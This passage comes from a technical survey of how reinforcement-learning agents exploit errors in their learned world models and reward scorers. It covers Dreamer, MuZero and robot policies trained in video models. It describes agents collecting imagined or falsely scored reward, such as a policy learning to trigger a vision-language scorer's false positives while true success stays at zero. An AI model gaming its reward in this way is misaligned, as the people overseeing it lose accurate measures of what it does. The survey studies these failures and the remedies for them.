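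Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a tendency of imagined trajectories to move towards states common in the training data. Suppose a simulated cheetah trips. If the recordings contain many strides and few falls, the model may predict that the cheetah recovers and runs on. Each imagined stride is familiar, so the five networks' predictions agree and the reward predictor scores it as good running, even though the cheetah in the simulator is lying on its back. Models that predict body positions directly tend to fail more obviously, because their predictions become unstable and the disagreement grows with the error.

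The models also systematically overestimated rewards when they imagined without new images, but their estimates were accurate when they received an image before each prediction. The reward predictor therefore seems to work well on correct states, and the overestimates seem to come from the states that the dynamics predictor supplies.

This bias could change which policy looks best. A model that predicts a recovery from every fall will overrate a reckless gait more than a careful one, because the reckless gait involves more falls. Berger and colleagues suggest that the bias may distort what the policy learns, but they didn't measure this. Their evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of a much larger internal state, and they present it as an observation, not a definitive finding. All four tasks also gave frequent rewards, and the drift has less time to develop over 16 steps.

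### Learning from another agent's experience

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much DreamerV3 depends on collecting its own data. On each of 31 tasks, they trained an ordinary "active" agent, then gave its complete recordings to a "passive" agent, which started from different random weights and could not collect its own data. A "tandem" agent received the same batches as the active agent, in the same order.

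The passive and tandem agents generally did worse, and the tandem agent did worst. In one task, the agent had to move a ball through a maze, and only the active agent succeeded. The median location on its route appeared 650 times in the recordings, compared with 54.5 times for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent, so both had moved into places that their models had much less data on. At one point, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was far away.

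All three agents learned from the same data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the difference. Chen and colleagues propose that each policy finds different errors in the world model. Training on the recordings corrects the errors that attracted the active agent, but not the ones that would attract a different policy.

In a further experiment, the tandem agent received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every stage of training. It still performed worse on some tasks, including one with a four-legged robot, though hardly any worse on a hopping task. A world model can apparently be good enough for the policy whose experience corrected it and still make misleading predictions for another policy.

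The critics of the passive and tandem agents consistently gave high values to the starts of episodes that earned little reward. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, but so could errors in the critic alone. On a pick-and-place task, even the active agent's value error was larger than the true return. On one running task, the passive agent overestimated its returns with little effect on its performance. Chen and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers found a similar decline in agents without world models. The false image in the maze is a mistake about where the ball is now, which can ruin an episode even if no false reward influenced training.

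When 10% of the data came from the passive agent's own actions, it usually performed as well as the active agent. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the agent's own data only when the model's error on the agent's test episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on the recordings. This achieved similar performance with an average of 5.67% of the data coming from the agent's own actions across the 31 tasks. The total amount of interaction was higher, because the agent also needed regular test episodes to determine when to add data.

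### Why expert recordings can be worse than random ones

The kind of recording matters as well as the amount. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) adapted DreamerV2 to learn from fixed recordings. On a walking task, the agent scored 28.7 out of 100 after learning from recordings of random movements and 4.8 after learning from recordings of an expert. An agent that simply copied the expert's actions scored 91.5.

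Expert recordings, unlike the random ones, contain few stumbles, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting that a bad action will cause one. A policy trained in this model has no reason to avoid such actions, whereas a policy that copies the expert seldom tries them. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in DreamerV3 when they trained a passive agent only on the second half of the active agent's recordings, which contained its more skilful behaviour, and they found that adding exploratory data helped.

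Lu and colleagues had already reduced the predicted reward wherever an ensemble of models disagreed, but the agent still failed on the expert data. The reason is unclear from the scores. It may be the drift that Berger and colleagues describe, since models trained only on good walking could predict, with little disagreement, a return to good walking after almost any action.

In *Making Offline RL Online*, Wang, Yang and colleagues measured overestimation on six simulated robot-arm tasks by comparing the critic's predictions with the rewards the policy earned over 500 steps. Lu and colleagues' version of DreamerV2 often overestimated its returns. So did CQL, which has no world model and deliberately lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. Learning from fixed recordings can therefore cause overestimation even without imagined trajectories.

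Their remedy adds a second critic, which learns from live practice on a related task in a simulator. Training lowers the first critic's estimate only when it is higher than the second's. The resulting values were close to the true ones, and the average return was 4,241, against 2,730 for the adapted DreamerV2. Lowering all the estimates led to underestimates. The method needs a suitable simulator, which a designer with only recordings may not have.

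### A maze with almost no reward

One small preprint by an independent researcher reports a large gap in an agent that does collect its own data. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, trained DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and almost never receives a reward. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Training steps | Imagined reward | Real reward in the replay buffer | Ratio |
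|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

The difference between the imagined and real reward grew from about 0.1 to 1.47. This is more informative than the ratio Khassanov emphasises, in which the imagined reward was about 50 times the real reward at the end. The ratio was already 50 after 100,000 steps, and it is large mainly because the real reward is close to zero. Recent improvement in the policy can't explain much of the difference, since the policy's return in real tests stayed below 0.05. Such improvement would produce some gap even with a perfect model, because the buffer also contains the experience of earlier, weaker policies.

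In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05. This fits the explanation that when rewards are rare, the reward predictor is trained on almost no examples of success and so has little evidence about which states should score high. New data would normally correct a false reward, but only if the robot reaches the state in question. A reward predicted for an imagined state that never occurs in the real maze would therefore go uncorrected. Khassanov's results don't establish that this happened, and one comparison in one kind of maze is weak evidence that sparse reward is the root cause.

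The proposed early warning is less convincing. Khassanov reports that a fall in the KL divergence between the encoder's states and the predicted ones preceded the gap by about 50,000 steps, with a correlation of −0.91. However, the divergence fell and the gap rose steadily throughout training. Two such trends will correlate strongly at almost any delay, whether or not one causes the other.

Khassanov suggests three remedies: putting more weight on the dynamics loss when the divergence drops below 0.5 nats, penalising disagreement among several reward predictors, and replaying rewarding experiences more often. The first would have little effect on standard DreamerV3 unless the designer also changed the cut-off, because DreamerV3 switches that loss off below 1 nat. The 14-fold reduction in the gap that Khassanov gives for the three together is predicted from a model, not measured.

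### Diamonds from recordings of people

Dreamer 4 seems vulnerable to this kind of wireheading because it trains in imagination and never corrects its world model against the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes how it learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself until the final test. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

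The policy begins by imitating the human players. When it then trains in imagination, it pays a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of that imitation. The penalty is 0.3 times the KL divergence

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the frozen copy, and the sum runs over the possible actions a. If the policy always takes an action that the copy takes half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. If it always takes an action that the copy takes once in 1,000 times, the divergence is about 6.9. The policy can therefore choose freely among the things people commonly do, but strange movements like those that stopped the fireballs in VizDoom become expensive.

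Dreamer 4's policy update also depends only on whether an imagined return was above or below the critic's estimate, not on the size of the difference. A greatly overrated trajectory therefore has no more influence than one that was slightly better than predicted.

Other precautions keep the world model from making overly optimistic predictions. The model is frozen in this phase of training and receives no information about the current task. Recordings of people trying to mine a diamond contain more diamonds than other recordings do, so a model given the task might predict a diamond whatever the agent did. Half of the sequences in the later training phases show someone completing a task, which gives the policy and the reward model more successes to learn from. The designers kept these sequences out of the training for video prediction to avoid optimistic predictions.

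The results come from 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game:

| Item obtained | Imitation alone | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, but it did so in only about seven of 1,000 episodes. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that imagination helped, because Dreamer 4 got the pickaxe 12 percentage points more often than a policy that had learned from the same recordings with the same world model. It was also faster, taking an average of 13.3 minutes in successful episodes instead of 17.

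People who played inside the world model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes change into other items. These changes could be a serious weakness because many of the rewards are for obtaining items, and the policy might be rewarded for obtaining iron when a stone had simply turned into it. The policy's success rates in the real environment show that such errors did not outweigh what it learned. They don't include how often it succeeded in imagination, so the size of the exploitation gap is unknown.

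The table also doesn't show which precaution mattered most, since it compares only agents with and without imagination training. The penalty for unusual behaviour applies to each action separately, not to whole sequences. A policy that always takes an action the human players choose half the time incurs only a small penalty at each step, but a policy imitating those players would produce the same 20-step sequence only about once in a million tries. Dreamer 4 could therefore still exploit its model through a long series of ordinary moves.

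## MuZero-style agents

MuZero-style agents search with their world model every time they act, so an error in the model can lead to a bad choice at any move. Their models are unreliable at predicting the results of unusual behaviour. The agents still play very well, largely because a learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, whose results the model predicts better.

### A learned substitute for the rules

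Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which searches using the true rules of a board game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. Its model consists of three neural networks:

- The *representation function* h turns past observations into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
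- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts a reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The superscripts count imagined steps. The policy p is called the *policy prior* because it gives the probability of each action before any search.

In the cleaning robot, h would turn recent camera images into a list of numbers. Those numbers only have to support good predictions of rewards, values and the results of search. They don't have to describe the room, and the robot never has to reconstruct an image from them.

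### How the search chooses what to imagine

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one state at a time. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows actions down the tree until it reaches one that has not been tried from that point. The dynamics function predicts the resulting state and reward, and the prediction function estimates the state's value. MuZero then updates the average value of every action on the path using this estimate and the predicted rewards along the path.

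At each state, the simulation takes the action with the highest score

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(a) is its probability under the prior. N(a) counts the simulations that have taken the action, and N is the total for all actions at that state. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term favours actions that the prior recommends and the search has seldom tried. After 50 simulations in Atari games or 800 in board games, MuZero chooses a real action, favouring those that the search tried most often.

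Suppose the robot's prior gives sweeping a probability of 95% and spinning 5%. The search has put the value of sweeping at 0.5. It has not tried spinning, which therefore starts at 0, but the model would wrongly value it at 1. After 49 simulations of sweeping, the scores are about 0.67 for sweeping and 0.44 for spinning, so a robot with a budget of 50 never imagines a spin. With a budget of 800, it first tries spinning after about 100 simulations, gets the false value, and spends nearly all the remaining 700 on it. The prior delays the search from reaching an overrated action but doesn't rule the action out. (During training, MuZero adds noise to the prior at the present state, which can make the search try unlikely actions sooner.)

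### Three predictions and their targets

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience, encodes its first observation, and feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics function for K steps. In the original experiments K was 5. Leaving out a small penalty on the size of the network's weights, the loss is

Σₖ [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ)]

The first term moves the policy prior towards π, the share of simulations that each action received in the search. The second moves the value towards a target z, and the third moves the predicted reward towards the real reward u. In Atari games the value target is

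zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The value target z adds n real rewards to ν, the value that the search gave to the state n steps later. Since ν comes from predicted rewards and values, the target depends heavily on imagination. With n = 5 and the Atari discount factor of 0.997, ν has a weight of 0.985. If the reward were the same at every step, the five real rewards would make up only 1.5% of the target. In board games, z is the real result of the game, which is a much more reliable basis for the value function.

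This training has one advantage over DreamerV3's, in which the reward predictor learns only from states computed from real images. MuZero also trains its reward and value predictions on imagined states, by comparing the predictions with what really followed. If the dynamics function keeps producing states whose predicted reward or value is too high, the loss will correct this, but only for actions the agent actually took and only a few steps ahead.

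### Value equivalence

A model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies if it predicts the right value for each of them, whatever else it gets wrong. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, summarise a formal definition by Christopher Grimm and colleagues. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and calculate

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)]

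once in the environment and once in the model. The model is value equivalent of order k if the two results agree for every policy in the chosen set and every function in a chosen set of functions. As k grows without limit, the last term vanishes and only the ordinary value of each policy is left. Grimm and colleagues call this limit *proper value equivalence*. It guarantees optimal planning if the set includes every deterministic policy.

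An agent cannot exploit a model that is value equivalent for every policy the agent considers, because the model ranks those policies correctly. Value equivalence for only some of these policies gives much less protection. For example, the cleaning robot's model correctly predicts the return of sweeping, so it is value equivalent for that policy, but the robot still spins because the model overestimates the return of spinning.

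A model like MuZero's may be harder to exploit than one that predicts images, because it doesn't use capacity on irrelevant visual detail and is trained to predict the quantities that the search uses. But a few numbers per step constrain a model much less than a whole image does. For example, if an agent has never received a reward, a model that predicts zero everywhere fits the rewards perfectly. People also can't look at the imagined states to see what has gone wrong.

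Training the model to reconstruct observations may matter less than these arguments suggest. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) reran some of their MuZero experiments with a model that also had to do this. The model was slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much the same. He and colleagues suspect that richer training signals would help more when data is scarce.

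### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

He et al. tested whether MuZero learns a value-equivalent model. They trained agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned. This tests the dynamics and the predicted rewards, but not the value function.

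The models predicted the results of their own agents' behaviour almost perfectly over short horizons, but their error grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. They were therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that had collected their data.

Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents tried fewer alternatives.

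Researchers used a MuZero agent's model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. An agent with such a model could overlook a good plan because the model underestimates its value.

### Searching without the policy prior

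To test how much these errors matter for planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with the policy prior and then with "free search", which gives every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value function with random imagined play, so that the result would depend on the model. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true dynamics.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
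|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Steps ahead in model training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Steps ahead in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Learned model, free search | Works to some degree | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Learned model, search with the prior | Beats the prior alone | Beats the prior alone | Does not beat the prior alone |

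In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with the learned model improved on the agent's policy much less than searching with the true dynamics, even with the prior. In both tasks, removing the prior also harmed searches with the learned model more than searches with the true dynamics. More simulations did not quickly close the gap, which they should have done if the prior only saved time.

A further check in Cart Pole supports the explanation that the prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. After 2,000 training steps, the trajectories imagined under the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual behaviour and had smaller value errors than those from free search.

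Other factors may have contributed to the complete failures. The searches looked up to 128 steps ahead, but the models had been unrolled for only 5 or 10 steps in training, so some errors that seem to come from unfamiliar actions may instead come from searching too far ahead. In Breakout, removing the prior did not hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true dynamics. Search without the prior may play Breakout poorly with any model, since random play seldom earns points.

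### Does the search seek out overrated plans?

The experiments show that an agent could exploit the model's errors, but that the search mostly prevents this. The theorem on exploitability suggests that an imperfect model will misrank some policies, and free search shows that the errors are large enough to cause bad decisions. The prior limits the damage by keeping most unfamiliar plans out of the search tree. This protection is a side effect, because AlphaZero used the same prior with perfect rules, where its only purpose was to speed up the search.

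He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their sign, so their results don't show that the search favors overrated plans. A model that underrates every unfamiliar plan by 5 points and one that overrates every unfamiliar plan by 5 have errors of the same average size, but a search selects familiar plans in the first model and unfamiliar ones in the second. Free search could also fail because the model underrates the good plans, or because its predictions are too similar to guide a choice. A direct test would compare the predicted and real returns of the plans the search selects, and check whether this gap is larger than for plans it only considers.

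Hamrick and colleagues came closer to showing that the search favors overrated actions. They replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. It collapsed even when the planner used the true simulator, so errors in the learned dynamics could not explain the collapse.

Hamrick and colleagues included Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, among their tasks. With five simulations, breadth-first search evaluates the result of each action and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This worked much worse than following the prior, so the value function must have ranked some bad actions above better ones. They suggest that the value function makes larger errors about actions the agent seldom takes. Its estimates for the usual actions are probably fairly good, so it most likely overrated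 the unusual ones.

### How much planning adds

Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much MuZero gains from search at different stages. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero 100%. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search when acting had a median score of 46.7%. Deeper search during training, both to choose actions and to set targets for the policy, raised the median to 90.3%. Search at test time accounted for the rest, and it helped most in Go and in swinging a two-link pendulum upright. In a separate comparison without Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points.

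The large improvement suggests that search during training mostly taught the policy useful behaviour, though it could have taught the policy to exploit the model, as training in imagination can. The agent also acted on its search results in the real task, so new experience could correct a plan that looked good only in the model.

Increasing the search to 625 simulations per move at test time lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual budget. Using the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. The larger search may have helped little partly because the policy had already learned most of what search could offer.

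Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar difference between games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari games, its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly. They suggest the Atari models were less accurate. The value targets may matter too, since those in Go come from the results of actual games.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to much larger searches in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. Performance kept rising in Go and in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. It stayed the same in Pong, where the agent already played perfectly, and fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations. The declines are consistent with the spinning example if the model overrates some unlikely actions, because a larger budget lets the search reach them.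 They could also come from errors that accumulate as the tree gets deeper, which is Guei and colleagues' explanation.

Averaging may be another reason MuZero tolerates errors. The search values an action by averaging over many imagined states, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong the errors stayed within a limited range but did not cancel, because most were in the same direction. Averaging therefore does not correct a model that consistently overrates an action.

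### What the hidden states represent

Guei and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or images, to see what those states contain. The decoded boards in Go and Gomoku stayed accurate for several imagined steps and became blurry by step 20. The decoded Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout. The quality of the Atari images fell sharply beyond five steps, the number used in training.

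The decoder also showed what happens when the search goes past the end of a game. AlphaZero uses the game's rules to stop the search there, but MuZero's model continues. In one imagined Gomoku game, Black won and White then completed five in a row. MuZero is trained to predict that nothing changes after a game ends, and its predicted value still favoured Black. A naive model might have counted White's row as a win, which would have let a losing player escape defeat in imagination. On average, MuZero's values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end.

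*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil et al., 2021) studied much simpler tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. It found that the hidden states largely preserved the car's position and speed, although the model was not trained to preserve either, and that states with similar values were grouped together. However, the states predicted by the dynamics function often lay in a completely different region from those the representation function computed for the same moments.

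This mismatch may be harmless, because two different hidden states can lead to identical predictions. Some agents solved the hill task even when they saw the real state only once every ten steps. But the mismatch makes errors harder to notice, since an imagined state that looks nothing like an encoded one may still be sound. De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses that tie imagined states to real ones. The agents learned the hill task faster but showed no benefit on Cart Pole.

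### When the rewards change

An out-of-date value function can also mislead the search. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested this on a version of the hill task with two places where an episode can end. At first, reaching the top earned 4 and stopping at the bottom earned 2, so from most positions the car should go to the top. The experimenters cut the reward at the top to 1 and let the agent practise only near the top, where it could not avoid experiencing the change. They then started the car between the two places to see where it would go.

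An ideal planner would go to the bottom immediately, because it has an accurate model of how the car moves and has seen the new reward. MuZero needed more training first. Van Seijen and colleagues measured the delay by adding up training steps, weighted by how often the agent still failed the test. An ideal planner would score 0, while MuZero scored about 2,200 at its best setting and Sarsa, a standard method without a world model, scored about 7,300.

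They left the cause open. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, suggest that part of the cause is that MuZero updates values only for the states it visits. During practice near the top, the values of states further away would still reflect the old reward of 4. Search could correct this only if it reached the top, but getting there takes 80 to 120 steps, and a tree built from 50 simulations can be at most 50 steps deep.

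Wan and colleagues tested this on simpler agents in a small grid, not on MuZero. One agent updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step and adapted to the new reward. Another had the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state, and it failed to adapt. It mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward.

If this explanation is right, MuZero was pursuing a reward that was gone according to its own model. This error leads the agent to the place where experience will correct it, unlike an error about actions the agent never takes.

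### Learning only from recordings

An agent that learns from fixed recordings never gets that correction. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) adapted MuZero to this setting as MuZero Unplugged, described in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*. It repeatedly searches from recorded states using the latest version of the model, and trains on the results. It does not penalise uncertainty or constrain the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

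That should make it easy to exploit the model. The policy prior learns from the search, not from the recorded actions, so it can drift away from the data and lead the search away too. Yet on 46 Atari games, with 200 million recorded frames for each, MuZero Unplugged achieved a median normalised score of 265%, against 156% for the best alternative and 54% for imitating the recordings. It matched or beat the agent that had produced the recordings in 44 games.

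Schrittwieser and colleagues also tried ignoring the prior and choosing the action with the highest predicted value after one imagined step. This scored 240%, compared with 203% for sampling actions from the policy, so the value function was a useful guide even without the prior, unlike in Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first searches. The difference may be partly due to the amount of data and to Sokoban's rewards being much rarer than those in most Atari games.

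The method needs recordings that cover the actions the agent might consider, because the model can't learn the reward for an action that never appears. It also needs enough recordings. With only 40 episodes of a cart-pole task, the model and value function overfitted, and the final score was 343, down from a best of 594 during training.

Robot control needs one more change, because the search cannot try every possible movement. It considers only a sample of actions from the policy, which at first is unlikely to include the recorded action. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore add the recorded action to the sample and give it a prior probability of 25%. The search then considers at least one action whose result is in the data, though it may still select another.

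*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) reports that MuZero Unplugged may struggle with limited data, chance events, poorly designed models and small computing budgets. Its method replaces tree search with a single imagined step, which leaves less room for errors to build up. The method scored 43% higher on the Atari benchmark and reached a normalised score of 150% in one hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged.

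### Later versions

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four successors to MuZero: EfficientZero, Gumbel MuZero, Sampled MuZero and Stochastic MuZero. Some of their changes affect how easily an agent could exploit its model. EfficientZero adds a loss that keeps imagined states close to encoded ones, much as de Vries and colleagues proposed. Gumbel MuZero plays Go well with two or four simulations per move, which gives its search few chances to find overrated actions.

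*TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand many parts of the search tree at once, which makes large searches faster. That should help in games like Go, but in games like Breakout, where very large searches made MuZero play worse, the extra speed could be harmful unless the model is also more accurate. He et al. warn that their results may not carry over to versions of MuZero with additional losses.

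## Robot policies trained in video world models

Since 2025, several research groups have trained robot policies inside models that generate video. People can watch these models' predictions, unlike MuZero's hidden states. The videos sometimes show the robot succeeding when the same actions would fail in reality. A policy can get unearned reward from a false video, or from a wrong judgement about an accurate one. The policies in these experiments usually still improved at the real task, but they tended to succeed more often in the generated videos than in reality.

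### How the training works

The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "close the drawer", and outputs robot movements. It first learns by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can then improve it, but this requires many attempts, which are slow on a physical robot and can damage the robot.

*WMPO* (2025) replaces the robot with a video model during this stage. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, use a similar procedure:

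1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and chooses some actions.
2. The video model generates the frames that should follow those actions. The policy treats them as camera images and acts again, for up to 40 steps.
3. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images as well as text, gives the finished video a reward of 1 if the task looks complete and 0 otherwise.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting image, and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

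Some other groups use a small success classifier in step 3. In step 4, each attempt gets an *advantage*,

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54. If all eight get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them.

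An error that adds the same amount to every reward in a group is therefore harmless, but a single false success can do a lot of harm. If all eight attempts in a group fail but the scorer passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, the highest possible in a group of eight.

Sharma and colleagues tested their policy on real robots, with 50 attempts at each task:

| Task | Imitation only | Trained in a software simulator | Trained in the video model |
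|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

A policy that had mainly learned to exploit the video model would not have improved this much. The four tasks were not in the reinforcement learning set of the policy trained in the video model, whereas the simulator-trained policy was trained on digital copies of them.

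### Two ways to reward a failed grasp

Suppose a gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup. In reality, the gripper rises empty. But if the video model was trained on few misses, it may generate frames in which the cup rises too. The scorer correctly detects a lifted cup in those frames and gives a reward of 1.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case like this, in which the model generates a successful grasp but the real grasp fails. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing video models, including Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2, often turned near misses into successes. It notes that most robot recordings were made for imitation learning and so show mainly successes. DreamerV2 had a similar problem when it learned only from expert recordings.

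The scorer can also fail when the video is accurate. If the empty gripper passes in front of the cup, the scorer may mistake this for a grasp. A better video model would not correct that mistake.

Liu and colleagues measured errors in the video and errors in the predicted reward separately. They trained a video model on near misses as well as successes, and had it predict the reward from the same internal representation it uses to generate frames. Across 400 test clips from eight tasks, the video showed the correct outcome 88.5% of the time, and the predicted reward was correct 87.25% of the time. The shared representation makes it unsurprising that the two figures were close on most tasks. It also means the predicted reward is not an independent check on the video, since a convincing false success will probably get a high reward.

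### When only the scorer is wrong

The clearest case of a policy exploiting a scorer comes from MetaWorld, a conventional physics simulator, rather than a world model. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. A vision-language model judged the task at every step, using images that showed what had really happened in the simulator. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

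The scorer's error rates on successful demonstrations suggest why. It gave a reward at 5.3% of the moments before the nut was in place, but at only 0.6% of the moments afterwards. The policy could learn to seek out the moments that produced false positives, even though they were rare. It also had little incentive to finish the task, because the scorer was less likely to reward a finished one.

On another task, moving a can, the same scorer recognised every success but also marked 26.1% of unfinished moments as successes, often while the robot was still picking up the can. Gumbsch and colleagues reduced this to zero by having a second vision-language model rewrite the scorer's instructions, using three demonstrations to find the scorer's mistakes. The new instructions also made the scorer miss 31.2% of real successes. They accepted this because false positives harm training more, and the rewritten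 instructions produced better policies in simulation and on a real robot. But the demonstrations contain only competent behaviour, so a scorer with no false positives on them could still accept strange behaviour that a policy discovers later.

### Imagined success against real success

When researchers train a policy entirely in a video model, both kinds of error can contribute to the gap. *ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, using the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world. On the tasks that involve handling different objects, the policy's success rate as measured by the video model and classifier rose to around 85%, while its true success rate stalled at 68.8%. The final exploitation gap may differ from these roughly 16 points, because the paper's main comparison gives a true rate of 77.6% after 300 training steps.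 Both true rates are far above the policy's starting rate of 36.4%, so errors in the model limited its improvement but did not reverse it.

Jiang and colleagues also found that imagined success could keep rising while true success lagged behind. They then collected 1,000 attempts from the improved policy and used them to update the video model, which brought the two rates closer together. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, this procedure reached an average true success rate of 82.5%, compared with 77.5% when all 2,500 training attempts came from the original policy. The amount of data was the same, so the difference came from training the video model on the behaviour it would have to predict. DreamerV3 benefited similarly from its own experience.

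Liu and colleagues ran a similar cycle on a real robot. Training in the video model raised success at placing a cup by 23.4 points and at pushing a cube by 13.3 points. Updating the model with new attempts and training again added another 13.3 points on each task.

How much a policy improves depends heavily on how accurate the video model is. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training in the least accurate of three video models raised success on LIBERO's object tasks by only 0.8 points, while training in the other two raised it by 13.8 and 33.4 points. Longer tasks are also harder. Jiang and colleagues report that WMPO raised average success on LIBERO from 40.5% to 50.9% but left success on the longest tasks at 13.8%.

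Agreement between a video model and a real robot before training is weaker evidence of the model's reliability than it looks. *WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a video model and on a real robot for two policies on three tasks, with 120 attempts in each setting, and found a correlation of 0.97. This was before any reinforcement learning in the model, so neither policy had had a chance to adapt to the model's errors. A high correlation also shows only that the model tends to rank policies correctly. It would be just as high if the model added 20 percentage points to every success rate.

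### Detecting hallucinated frames

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the reward for videos that are probably false. Their method resembles the pessimistic penalties that others apply where a model is uncertain, but it uses a network trained to recognise *hallucinations*, frames that don't match what the actions would really produce.

The detector takes eight generated frames, the actions used to generate them, the current image and the first image of the attempt, and outputs a score H between 0 and 1. To train it, Chen and colleagues ran the video model on recorded actions and compared each generated clip with a real one. They used three measures to compare the clips' visual features, depth and motion, and a fourth to rate image quality. The target for H was one minus the average of the four measures.

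The detector was tested on 50 video clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Given a hallucinated clip and a non-hallucinated one, it would score the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. Poor image quality alone would identify the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the detector's training target.

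The method then softens the reward R to

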